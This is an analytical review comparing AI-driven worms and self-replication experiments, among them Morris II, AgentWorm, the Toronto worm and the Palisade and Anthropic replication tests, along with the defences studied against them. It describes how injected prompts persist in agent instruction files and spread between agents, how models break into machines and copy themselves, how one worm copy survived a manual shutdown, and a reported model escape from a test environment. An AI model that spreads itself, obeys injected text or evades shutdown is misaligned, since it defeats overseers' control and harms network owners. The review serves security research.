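The paper's introduction states that the worm "successfully exploited 73.8% of the network" and replicated to 61.8% of it. The second percentage is right, because 20.4 of 33 machines is 61.8%. The first is not. The worm gained privileged access to 23.1 machines on average:

23.1 ÷ 33 = 70.0%

23.1 ÷ 31.3 = 73.8%

The published figure is thus the share of machines with a correctly identified weakness, not the share of the network. The totals confirm this, since the worm captured 346 of a possible 495 machines over 15 runs, or 69.9%. Excluding the ten cases where a machine could not be exploited raises the share only to 71.3%.

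The error is small, a little over one machine per run, and does not affect the paper's argument, but it makes the worm look worse at replicating than it was. Going by the fall from 73.8% to 61.8%, the worm failed to copy itself to about one in six of the machines it controlled. The correct figure is about one in eight.

Nobody seems to have corrected the figure. It appears in the copy of the paper on the laboratory's website and in an archived copy of the 2 June preprint by Guan and colleagues.

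News reports rounded the worm's results. Fortune wrote that it broke into "nearly three-quarters" of the machines and set up "a permanent presence on nearly two-thirds of them". Seven in ten and three in five would be closer. "Permanent" is also an overstatement, since copies set themselves to restart in only two runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* avoids the rounding by giving the average numbers of machines instead of percentages.

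### Speed

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network. If that means half the machines were running a copy, the worm added one machine roughly every seven hours. In the last two days it added about four more, or one every 12 hours.

The Toronto worm spreads extremely slowly compared with older worms. It would have infected one machine in the roughly seven hours that WannaCry's first wave lasted. WannaCry could send the same exploit to every address, while the Toronto worm has to work out each attack and usually fails. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI security nonprofit, told Fortune that such a model "just sort of grinds relentlessly, looking for bugs", which fits the results.

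An ordinary worm's spread accelerates at first because every infected machine starts attacking others. Guan and colleagues found that their worm grew at a steady rate and then slowed. They attribute the slowdown to the worm running out of easy targets, but they don't explain the steady start. The most likely cause is that the worm's copies shared a pool of processors, so their total computing power didn't increase as the worm spread.

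The five days are therefore a poor guide to other networks, where the worm's pace would depend on how many captured machines have suitable processors.

Morris II has no comparable measurement because Cohen and colleagues counted emails rather than hours. The worm moves only when somebody's assistant writes an email, so it would hardly spread in an office over a weekend.

Suppose each assistant infected with Morris II automatically sends ten emails a day, always to people whose assistants are not yet infected, and 20% of the emails that reach a susceptible assistant infect it. If every recipient's assistant is susceptible, each infected assistant infects two more a day, so the total triples daily. If only one in ten is susceptible, the total grows by 20% a day and doubles about every four days. Real growth would be slower for all the reasons that make the 20% optimistic, and much slower where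 people check drafts before sending them. But under favourable conditions Morris II could spread faster than the Toronto worm, because an email takes one run of the model and a break-in takes hundreds.

### What the test network leaves out

The Toronto results come from a network where every machine was vulnerable, could contact every other machine, and had no active defences. Each of these conditions helped the worm spread.

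The proportion of vulnerable machines affects how fast the worm spreads as well as how many machines it eventually infects. If only 33 machines in a network of 330 had a weakness the worm could exploit, it would not know which ones they were. In the test it made about 64 attempts a week, and at that pace it would need more than a month to try each of the other 297 machines once. It might go faster if it gave up on those machines sooner than on vulnerable ones, or if it gained processors. But the 70% applies to a network where every machine was vulnerable, and the worm might capture a far smaller share of a whole company's machines. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

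The researchers let every machine on their network connect to every other, which gave the worm the widest possible choice of targets. They call this arrangement a worst case. Many organisations divide their networks so that, for example, a computer in the accounts office cannot contact the equipment on the factory floor. On a divided network, the worm would have to capture the particular machines that connect one part to another, and a single hard target among them could hold it up.

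The experiment also began with one infected machine already inside the network. The worm did not have to get in from the internet or cross from one organisation to another, and an outbreak on WannaCry's scale would require both. The Toronto worm relies on many attacks on ordinary weaknesses rather than the kind of elite exploit that Halstead and Righetti describe. A week-long test on 33 machines is too small to show whether that approach could work on hundreds of thousands.

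The experiment had no active defences, so nothing interrupted an attack in progress, and nobody cleaned up infected machines during the week. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes the experiment as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it could operate unnoticed.

The runs stopped after seven days, while the worm was still infecting new machines, and its model was small even for 2025. A longer run or a better model would probably have raised the totals, but changing the model would not have shown how the worm would do against defended machines.

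In the run that the researchers left out of their results, a copy of the worm found administrator passwords they had included by mistake and shared them with the other copies. The worm then spread rapidly because it no longer had to work out an attack for each machine. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which passed the passwords on to its new copies and started a second wave.

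It was right to leave this run out because an attacker would not normally start with the administrators' passwords, though a worm might find them as it spreads. Guan and colleagues warn that some machines hold login details for much of a network, and capturing one could greatly speed up a spread that would otherwise take days.

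## What changed with time and what differs by design

Morris II and the Toronto worm are more than two years apart, and they also differ in design. Morris II targets the language model in a victim's email assistant, using text that makes the model misbehave. The Toronto worm uses a language model to carry out its attacks, and its victims need not use AI at all. Because of this design difference, a direct comparison of their results can't isolate the effect of two years of progress. Morris II would still depend on somebody writing an email even if its victims' assistants ran the best models of December 2026.

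Comparing each worm with others of its own kind is more informative. The closest match for Morris II is AgentWorm, a 2026 worm that also spreads as text. The Toronto worm belongs with a series of experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines.

### Worms that spread as text

OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal AI agent. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to chat services and can let it run commands and edit files. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026, according to the paper *AgentWorm*, which first appeared that March and describes a worm of the same name.

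AgentWorm reaches an agent through a message in a chat channel shared with other agents. The message persuades the agent to add the worm's text to a file of standing instructions, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. From then on, the agent treats the text as its owner's wishes, carries out an added harmful task, and passes the worm on to other agents it meets. The researchers delivered the text through a web page, through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and directly in a chat message.

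They combined these routes with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the text stayed in the file, the harmful task ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the worm on during an ordinary conversation. That happened in 63% of trials. Add-ons worked best, at 82%, while web pages and chat messages succeeded a little over half the time. Success also varied by model, from 84% on Minimax-M2.5 to 40% on Kimi-K2.5.

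AgentWorm's 63% and the 20% that Cohen and colleagues measured for Morris II come from different tests, so they are not evidence that models became easier to infect between 2024 and 2026. Morris II had one chance per email, and a search had to find its text first. AgentWorm could make three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt alone, its average across the five models was about 46%. Once Morris II's text was in front of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model copied it more than 90% of the time.

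AgentWorm, however, has a much stronger hold on its host. Morris II's text sits in a database and has no effect until a search retrieves it, whereas OpenClaw always loads AgentWorm's text. In all 90 persistence tests, the text was still in place after five restarts.

*AgentWorm* overstates one difference from earlier attacks such as Morris II, which it describes as limited to a single hop. Cohen and colleagues had already passed Morris II through 20 simulated hops. AgentWorm's chains could run for at most five hops. They averaged 4.8 with add-ons and 4.1 with web pages, where each agent passes on the same fixed file or link. They averaged 3.0 with chat messages, because a model has to rewrite the message each time and the wording grew vaguer from one agent to the next.

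The AgentWorm team used unmodified OpenClaw, which makes its test more realistic than the 2024 test, which used a home-made email client. But all the agents ran on one physical computer and exchanged messages through a simulated channel, with no people present who might have noticed something odd. The team also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, where it succeeded in 57% of trials.

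Most of the difference between Morris II and AgentWorm comes from the products they attack. Both worms exploit a model's failure to separate instructions from data. But the assistants in the Morris II tests could only read, write and send email, while many people now run agents that can change their own instructions and control a computer. This change over time has more to do with what people let models do than with how capable the models are.

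### Prompt injection as malware

Ben Nassi, one of the creators of Morris II, has since helped to develop a broader account of such attacks. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use the word *promptware* for prompts, whether text, images or audio, that work like malware by exploiting the model inside an application. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The prompt gets into the model's input.
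2. A jailbreak overcomes the model's restrictions.
3. The prompt makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. The prompt survives beyond one session.
5. The attacker gains a channel for sending new orders.
6. The prompt spreads to other users, agents or applications.
7. The prompt does its harm.

Morris II covers five attack stages and skips two, the search for data and tools and the channel for new orders. In a set of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, Brodt and colleagues found no earlier attack that covered as many. The attacks of 2023 covered two or three stages, while those of 2025 and early 2026 often covered four or more. For attacks with at least four stages, the paper gives a total of 21 in its abstract and 15 in its introduction, and its table of incidents supports 21. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, so the trend may partly reflect which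 attacks attracted attention.

Their account also names the main difference between Morris II and AgentWorm, which is how each one persists. Morris II has *retrieval-dependent* persistence, because it acts only when a search finds it. AgentWorm's text enters the model's input in every session, so its persistence is *retrieval-independent*.

The Toronto worm is not promptware, because it does not exploit a model inside an application.

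### Models that copy themselves

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai began testing whether AI models could copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they reported success in more than half of their trials with two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. *AI can now replicate itself*, a news report on the study, gives the rates as 50% and 90% over ten trials.

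In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models. They gave each model a simple harness, a one-sentence instruction to copy itself to another simulated machine, and the login details it needed. The model had to work out for itself how to transfer its files, find and install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness on the new machine. A trial succeeded if the copy was running and answered a greeting.

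Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times, and one with only about 14 billion parameters succeeded three times. Because the researchers supplied the login, the test covered only replication, the last of a worm's three tasks, and not discovery or exploitation. A trial also counted as a success even if the copy did not make another copy, although the 2024 paper includes a case study in which a model created a chain of copies.

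The October 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative. It rates the 32-model study as weakly plausible evidence that models can replicate autonomously. It contrasts this with RepliBench, where models fell short on separate tests of the skills involved. The review bases its verdict on these two 2025 studies, so it provides little evidence about 2026 models.

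The Fudan group's experiments now include breaking into other computers. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that in recent experiments by Xudong Pan, models needed only a little prompting to hack into remote computers and copy themselves there to gain resources. WIRED also writes that the 11 models replicated when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". In the 2025 paper, however, the models behind that result were simply told to replicate, and avoiding shutdown was a separate scenario.

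### Hacking and copying in one run

The closest match to the Toronto worm appeared less than four weeks before it, on 7 May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research had a model break into a machine and install a working copy of itself there. They built four small web applications, each with one easy weakness and no defences. The prompt gave the agent the target and instructions to break in, find a login and copy the model and harness across, but the agent had to find the weakness and choose a method itself.

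The most successful open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy in 16 of 48 runs (33%). It ran on a single A100, one of the two types of processor the Toronto team used. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%). These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which the larger model did in 77 of 124 runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, and a determined attacker can reword the request, but an attacker who did not would have succeeded with the larger model in only 7% of runs.

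Air and colleagues also let copies attack further machines. In their most realistic test, they started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. Each step exploited a different weakness, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. This was a single demonstration, and chains were much less reliable in the repeated tests. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an existing copy produced the next one in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If those rates and the 19% for the first step were independent, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three steps.

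### Was the Toronto worm the first?

Guan and colleagues write that the combination of generated reasoning, self-replication and self-sustaining computing "has not been empirically demonstrated until now". Air and colleagues had already claimed to be the first to show a model break into a target and copy itself there in full. The Toronto paper's survey of earlier work does not mention their paper. The two papers appeared so close together that the teams probably worked independently.

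| | May 2026 experiment | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The researchers, who name it in the prompt | The worm, from the machines it finds |
| What are the targets? | Four web applications with one easy weakness each | 33 Linux, Windows and smart-device machines |
| Does the worm copy its own model? | Yes, at every step | Only in a separate test with logins supplied |
| How does it spread? | In a single line, for three steps | In many directions at once, for up to seven generations |
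| Can it use machines that are too small for the model? | No | Yes, they send requests to a larger machine |

Taken literally, the Toronto claim is wrong. The model in the May experiment worked out its own attacks, copied itself and ran on the machines it had captured, in one unbroken run. The Toronto team showed these abilities in separate experiments, because the copies in its main runs relied on the laboratory's shared processors.

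Guan and colleagues have a stronger argument if "self-sustaining" means a whole population of copies that share captured processors and keep running when some machines drop out. No earlier experiment described here had that design, but because of the shared processors, the main runs did not fully test it.

The Toronto worm spread in a new way. It had no advance information about where its targets were or what kind of machines they would be, and its copies worked in parallel for a week and exchanged passwords. The May agent followed a path that its researchers had laid out. The Toronto worm can therefore reasonably be called the first worm driven by a language model to spread through a varied network that it had to explore for itself, though the May experiment has the better claim to being the first complete cycle of hacking and self-copying.

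### Better models or better harnesses?

The May paper offers the best evidence against the view of Guan and colleagues that the harness matters more than the model. It put successive versions of the same models through the same test:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Gained administrator rights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
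| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |

Anthropic does not release the Claude models' parameters, so the models could not copy themselves and installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. OpenAI's models also tried to install Qwen, and their results also improved with newer versions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy in 132 runs, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, produced one in 12 of 36.

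The harness stayed the same within each family, so better models must explain most of the rise from 6% to 81%. The two Qwen models in the table are the same size, so size can't explain their difference. They produced zero and four working copies, too few to prove much, but the jump in administrator rights is hard to attribute to chance.

All three Claude models broke into these easy targets almost every time. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the model's files, while Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but could not get the copied model to answer. Over nine months, the models therefore improved mainly at installation rather than hacking.

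This helps explain how the Toronto worm could work with a small model from 2025. Its ready-made replication tools and the laboratory's shared processors handled much of the work that was hardest for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. At that step, a good harness may have made up for roughly a year of progress in models.

The May experiment also shows that a weak point in a harness can stop an attack partway. With the open-weight models, one agent was supposed to break in and then start a second agent to do the copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained administrator rights in 30 runs but started the second agent in only 15 of them. Air and colleagues used general-purpose harnesses they had not tuned for the task, and they expect better ones to raise the success rate.

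Other studies offer similar evidence. Guan and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, an attack system that outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a real organisation's network. Its harness creates extra agents as needed. They also cite work in which refined prompts and a little extra training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's results by more than 40%. ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models, though, so it supports the idea that a harness helps a strong model more than the idea that a harness can replace one.

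The Fudan results fall somewhere in between. All 32 models used the same harness, and their success rates correlated at 0.69 with their scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability. Squaring that figure suggests that general ability accounts for about half of the variation in success between models. No model that scored below 39 succeeded. A harness can make up for some missing knowledge, but a model apparently needs a certain level of ability before a simple harness is enough.

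Guan and colleagues are probably right about their own worm, where a good harness got much more out of a small model than earlier tests had. But their claim is too strong as a general rule. The effects of the model and the harness also interact, because a better model needs less help from the harness.

It is unclear how much of this was already possible when Morris II appeared. Pan and colleagues point out that some models could probably copy themselves as early as June 2024, three months after the first Morris II paper. Someone with the right harness and a stolen login might have managed the self-copying part of a worm then. But Air and colleagues cite a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Testing a 2024 model in the Toronto harness would be the most direct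 way to separate the effect of two years of progress from that of the new design, but nobody has published such a test.

### Progress since June 2026

The Toronto team used a model from 2025, and newer ones have gone further, such as GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's October tests of self-replication. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：小型AI模型或数月内可自我复制，能在智能烤箱等物联网设备上运行* (2026) reports that the company had not found any self-copying program in the wild, but had found that agents were getting better at each step and at passing their improvements on to later copies. An ordinary worm's copies all have the skills its author gave them, so a worm that could reliably pass on improvements might become harder to stop as it spread.

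A leading commercial model was already better at hacking than the Toronto worm before June. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities on its own and escaped from an isolated test environment, though it did not copy itself.

The Toronto worm's dependence on known weaknesses may be due more to its small model than to its design. But a worm can carry only a model whose parameters it can copy, so it could gain the ability to find unknown weaknesses only if open-weight models developed that ability and were small enough to run on captured machines.

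### Autonomy, cost and reach compared

The experiments differ too much for a single ranking, but they can be placed on the same three scales:

| | Autonomy | Who supplies the computing | Reach shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II (2024) | Low: fixed text that waits for somebody's email | The victim's email service | Email assistants, 20 simulated hops |
| Fudan test (2025) | Medium: the model plans the copying, with a login supplied | The researchers | One copy on one machine |
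| AgentWorm (2026) | Medium: the infected agent persuades others by itself | The infected agent's owner | OpenClaw agents, up to five hops |
| May 2026 experiment | High: the model finds the weakness in a named target | The captured machine, which the researchers rented | Servers with large processors, three hops |
| Toronto worm (2026) | High: the worm also picks its targets | Captured machines by design, a shared pool in the main runs | 33 varied machines, up to seven generations |

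Worms that spread as text have become somewhat more autonomous and can reach much more within each host. The attacker's costs have hardly changed, since the victims paid for the computing in both cases. *AgentWorm* projects that the worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 agents even if their owners cleaned up 5% of infections in each round of contact. The projection assumes that every agent regularly meets five others and is as easy to infect as those in the laboratory, so it is better read as a warning about closely connected agents than as a forecast.

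For models that copy themselves, the time and computing power needed depend heavily on the target. Each step of the May chain took about 54 minutes on one processor, which Air and colleagues say rents for $1–2 an hour. The Toronto worm averaged one new machine every eight hours and used two processors throughout, because it had to explore its network and faced harder targets. Copying a model such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 GB, also means moving far more data than copying Morris II, which is only a few paragraphs long. An expert interviewed in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the amount of data currently makes it infeasible for the most powerful models to spread this way.

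In AgentWorm, the victim's model is first a target and then an attacker. Once a message infects it, the model helps spread the worm by replying when the next agent expresses doubt and trying again after a refusal. It can also run commands on its owner's computer, so a text-based worm gains some of the power that the Toronto worm must get by breaking in. In one version of the test, infected agents fetched new instructions from a web address, which would let an attacker change their task after infection.

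None of these experiments used infected agents to break into other machines as the Toronto worm does. A worm that combined the two methods would not have to carry a model or find a large processor, because the agent's owner already supplies both. The owner may even pay for a leading commercial model, which would be much stronger than any model that fits on one captured processor. But the worm would then again depend on a company that could notice the misuse and cut off its access.

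## What would stop each worm, and how close either is to real use

Both worms need several conditions to hold at once, and defenders can remove most of those conditions with existing measures. The two worms require almost entirely different defences because Morris II depends on how an email assistant handles text and the Toronto worm depends on how an organisation runs its computers.

| What the worm depends on | Defence | Main weakness of the defence |
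|---|---|---|
| **Morris II:** the assistant stores mail from strangers | Store only trusted mail | An infected colleague counts as trusted |
| **Morris II:** replies go out without review | A person approves each draft | It takes time, and people may approve without reading |
| **Morris II:** the provider's model follows and copies the prompt | Better-trained models, filters, or a check for copied text | New wording may get through |
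| **Toronto worm:** known flaws and careless settings | Faster patching and regular checks | Every machine needs constant attention |
| **Toronto worm:** reused passwords | A different password for each machine | Old shared logins are hard to track down |
| **Toronto worm:** open internal networks | Dividing the network into parts | Machines that link the parts remain targets |
| **Toronto worm:** unnoticed processor use | Monitoring processors and network traffic | A later worm could try to hide its activity |

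### Limiting what an email assistant stores and copies

Cohen and colleagues consider limiting the assistant to saving only mail from an approved list of senders, or only mail its owner has sent or answered. An approved list would keep the attacker's first email out of Maria's database, but it would not protect Tom, who receives the worm from Maria, a colleague on his list. Under the second limit, Tom's assistant would still save Maria's infected email once he answered it. Both limits also give the assistant less material to draw on, which can make its replies less useful.

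Model developers can work on the underlying problem, which is that models confuse instructions with data. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) mentions putting instructions and data into separate channels, and training models to give their developers' instructions priority over untrusted text. Neither approach has ended the problem, since AgentWorm still succeeded in 63% of its trials in 2026. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also describes a worm that crosses between different agent programs in three hops without human action. The paper offers a defence with mathematical proofs, but these cover only attacks that fit their assumptions.

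An assistant can also filter incoming or outgoing text. A second language model could inspect every message, but this would require an extra model run each time. A length limit would flag ordinary long emails along with long malicious prompts, and a filter for known jailbreaks tends to miss new ones. Cohen and colleagues found none of these satisfactory and built their own guardrail.

### The Virtual Donkey

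The team named its guardrail the Virtual Donkey, after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. Morris II spreads by making the model repeat part of its input in its output, and the guardrail checks for this repetition. After the model writes an email, the guardrail compares it with each email in the model's input, using three standard measures of overlap. BLEU counts shared phrases, METEOR allows for partial matches, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. A small statistical model then uses the highest score on each measure to decide whether the email contains a worm. This adds little delay or computing cost because the language model does not have to run again.

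For the January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues generated 10,000 replies for 100 Enron employees, half of them with the worm's email in the model's input. They trained the guardrail on 70% of the replies and tested it on the rest. It caught every worm in the test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless replies.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Any detector will catch everything at a suspicious enough setting, and the team adjusted the setting until the guardrail missed nothing. An email provider would have to choose a setting before it encountered a new worm, so the results at the standard setting are a better guide. The table gives both, for the original test and for five others with unfamiliar material:

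| Test | Worms caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when adjusted to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Supermarket advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Twenty other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

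At the standard setting, the guardrail worked well against new harmful instructions and new jailbreaks. It did much worse on 1,500 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, where it missed about one worm in 16 and flagged one harmless reply in eight. Catching every worm there would mean flagging most harmless replies, making the guardrail useless. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the guardrail is robust against a different email collection.

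Imperfect detection could still slow the worm greatly, although Cohen and colleagues consider perfect detection critical. If one email in five would otherwise infect a new mailbox, catching 93.6% of infected emails would lower the rate to about one in 78.

False alarms may be the bigger problem in daily use. Suppose one reply in a thousand carries a worm. Out of 10,000 replies, a guardrail with the headline results would flag all 10 infected ones and about 150 harmless ones. People who see 15 false warnings for every real one may stop reading them, and the Virtual Donkey depends on users reading its warnings because it lets them decide whether to send the email. An assistant that replies automatically would have to hold flagged emails until somebody looked at them, which is still far less work than approving every draft.

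Cohen and colleagues did not test the guardrail against attackers who know how it works and write prompts to get past it. They therefore present it as a way to make attacks harder, not to prevent them.

### Can patching stop the Toronto worm?

Guan and colleagues say that patching one flaw closes one of the Toronto worm's routes but leaves others open. Live Science's headline about the worm, "You can't patch your way out of it", goes further than they do. They recommend faster patching. They advise organisations to use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses, to automate the checks that a flaw is real and that its patch works, and to forecast how long each patch will take. They also suggest installing less software on each machine, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

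The claim and the advice are compatible. They seem to conflict largely because "patching" can mean either installing software makers' updates or fixing every known weakness. Updates cannot fix a reused password or a mistake in a company's own website, so installing them all would not have protected the whole test network. Fixing every known weakness would have stopped the prototype, but few organisations could do that.

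Patching only some machines still helps, because neither the worm nor human attackers can use the patched flaw to take over those machines. In June 2026, Anthropic attributed a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

The worm also spreads slowly enough to give defenders time to act, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. It took about five days to reach half the test network. At that rate, roughly one machine every seven hours, it would have infected about seven of the 33 machines after two days. Defenders who noticed the infection and closed the remaining weaknesses by then could have saved most of the network. A worm with more processors would leave them less time, and Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

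### Barriers inside the network, and signs of infection

Dividing a network limits the damage even if some machines stay vulnerable. If the 33 test machines had been in three separate groups of 11, a worm released in one group could have infected at most 11 machines. At the experiment's infection rate, it would have infected about seven, compared with an average of 20 on the undivided network. Real divisions are less complete because some machines have to communicate across them.

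Guan and colleagues also recommend *zero trust*, which requires a machine to prove its identity and permissions for every request, even inside the organisation's own network. An infected printer could no longer connect to a file server just because both were in the same building. Zero trust works less well if the worm has found a valid login, so organisations also need a different password for each machine.

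Defenders have to clean the infected machines, fix the weakness that let the worm in, and change any passwords it found, because the surviving copies share those passwords and can attack a cleaned machine again. In the experiment, the worm infected another machine about every eight hours on average, so a team that cleaned and repaired machines faster than that could have reduced the number of infected machines.

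The prototype did little to hide its activity. Guan and colleagues list signs that monitoring software could look for, including unusual network connections from infected machines, login keys that no administrator added, and the same password on many machines. The worm's need for computing power should produce further signs. In an ordinary office, a graphics processor that is busy all night or a camera that keeps sending requests to a workstation would stand out. Both would be less noticeable in a research cluster where processors are always busy.

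Nobody has measured how well these defenses work, because the test network had no detection software. Guan and colleagues warn that the worm shows these signs only because they chose to leave some features out, and that a later worm could use its administrator rights to hide.

### Do model providers' controls matter?

Guan and colleagues call model providers' controls, such as refusing a request or limiting how much a customer uses, "structurally irrelevant" to their worm because it runs its own model. They argue that even perfect controls would not stop it from spreading. This is correct for a worm that is already loose and has captured a suitable processor. But developers still have some influence, because they decide which models an attacker can download.

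Anthropic, for example, first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, instead released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model can build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published their analysis, but CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also singled out GLM-5.3 among open-weight models for its cyber capabilities.

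Stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would have deterred casual misusers more than a determined worm builder. Guan and colleagues point out that people who run a model on their own machines can work around its refusals. The decision to publish the parameters therefore matters more, and a developer can't reverse it once others have downloaded them. However, a worm might not be able to carry GLM-5.3, because its victims would need enough memory to run the model.

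The websites that distribute open-weight models might also be able to help contain an AI worm. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could either carry its model's parameters with it or download them from a public site for each new infection. If it downloaded them, the site's operator might notice the pattern and block the downloads.

AI providers have much more power over Morris II, which depends on their models, than over the Toronto worm. They would have some power over a version of the Toronto worm that used stolen logins to commercial AI services.

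### How experts judged the Toronto worm

The research and advisory company Forrester treated the worm as a warning. Its *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* describes the worm as able to "reason, execute, and learn in complete autonomy". "Learn" is too strong, because the copies share passwords and findings but the model never changes. Forrester also notes that people had built experimental worms for decades, and that the 1988 Morris worm became an internet-wide disaster.

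Guan and colleagues recommend that outside experts review the containment of AI worm experiments separately from the science, with minimum requirements for isolation, monitoring and shutting a worm down. Their own isolation held, even in the run where they missed one copy of the worm during shutdown.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took a more mixed view in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He put the success rate for a full attack at about 37%, which he found high enough to be concerning but low enough to make the worm a useful test for future open-weight models. His figure is close to the 36% of attempts that gained administrator control, but only 32% of attempts ended with a new copy of the worm running.

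Clark expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release defenders that act like white blood cells. The idea is old. Forrester's list of early experiments includes Reaper, a 1970s program that moved between computers to delete another program, Creeper. A defender that entered other people's machines without permission would cause some of the same problems as a worm. Guan and colleagues propose a safer approach, adapting their worm so that organisations can use it to find and patch weaknesses on their own networks.

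The main sceptical argument, made by Jamieson O'Reilly and Dan Lahav among others, is that the test lacked defences. Guan and colleagues anticipate this objection in the Toronto paper. They accept that the missing defences and the weak model limit how ready their prototype is for use, but say that these limitations "do not constrain the threat class it instantiates".

This is good evidence that such a worm is possible. O'Reilly questions how far it would get in a real company, and only a test on a defended network could answer that. Guan and colleagues also want evaluators to test open-weight models together with their harnesses, since most published tests of hacking ability have used commercial models.

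Opinions were similarly divided on the May 2026 experiment, in which a model hacked and copied itself across three rented machines. Casanova-Mazet, an expert, told Live Science that "the trajectory" was new, meaning how quickly success rates had risen within a year. According to the article's headline, experts thought it was too soon to panic.

### Anthropic's October 2026 tests

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that small AI models might be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices. They argued that such a program would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. They also argued that, unlike ordinary malware, it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

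The researchers' main test of spreading used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They put a worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole sequence, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026). It reached seven in the remaining trial (量子位, *Claude团队又搞事*, 2026).

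However, GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with eight billion parameters, on the devices instead of copying itself. A worm that ran entirely on household devices would have to make its decisions with the small model it carried, and the smaller models in the test could not complete the sequence.

The targets were also easy to enter. Reuters notes in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton (2026) explains in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they left open a debugging connection that required no login. The researchers call their results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

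Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thought the limits undermined the whole study. He wrote that it "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the targets required no login.

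The missing login is the most serious of these objections, because the Toronto worm failed most often at breaking in. The instructions to spread matter for judging whether a model would replicate on its own initiative, but much less for judging a worm, since an attacker would give it the same instructions. Kurtzer is also right that no small model completed the sequence, but the study's title says only that models "may be capable" of replicating without a data centre.

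Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026, as the researchers forecast, it would still have to break into protected devices and keep running on them.

When small models in the study left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The Toronto worm's copies also share information, but mostly about their targets. Notes about installation would help most on a network of similar devices, where the same problems keep coming up.

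Two million hijacked household gadgets would provide only roughly as much computing power as a laboratory like Toronto's, which used 30 processors, but they would be much harder to find and switch off. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that the gadgets, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of a model and produce 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 H100 processors. At the speed the researchers measured on their television boxes, the total would be closer to 52,000 tokens per second.

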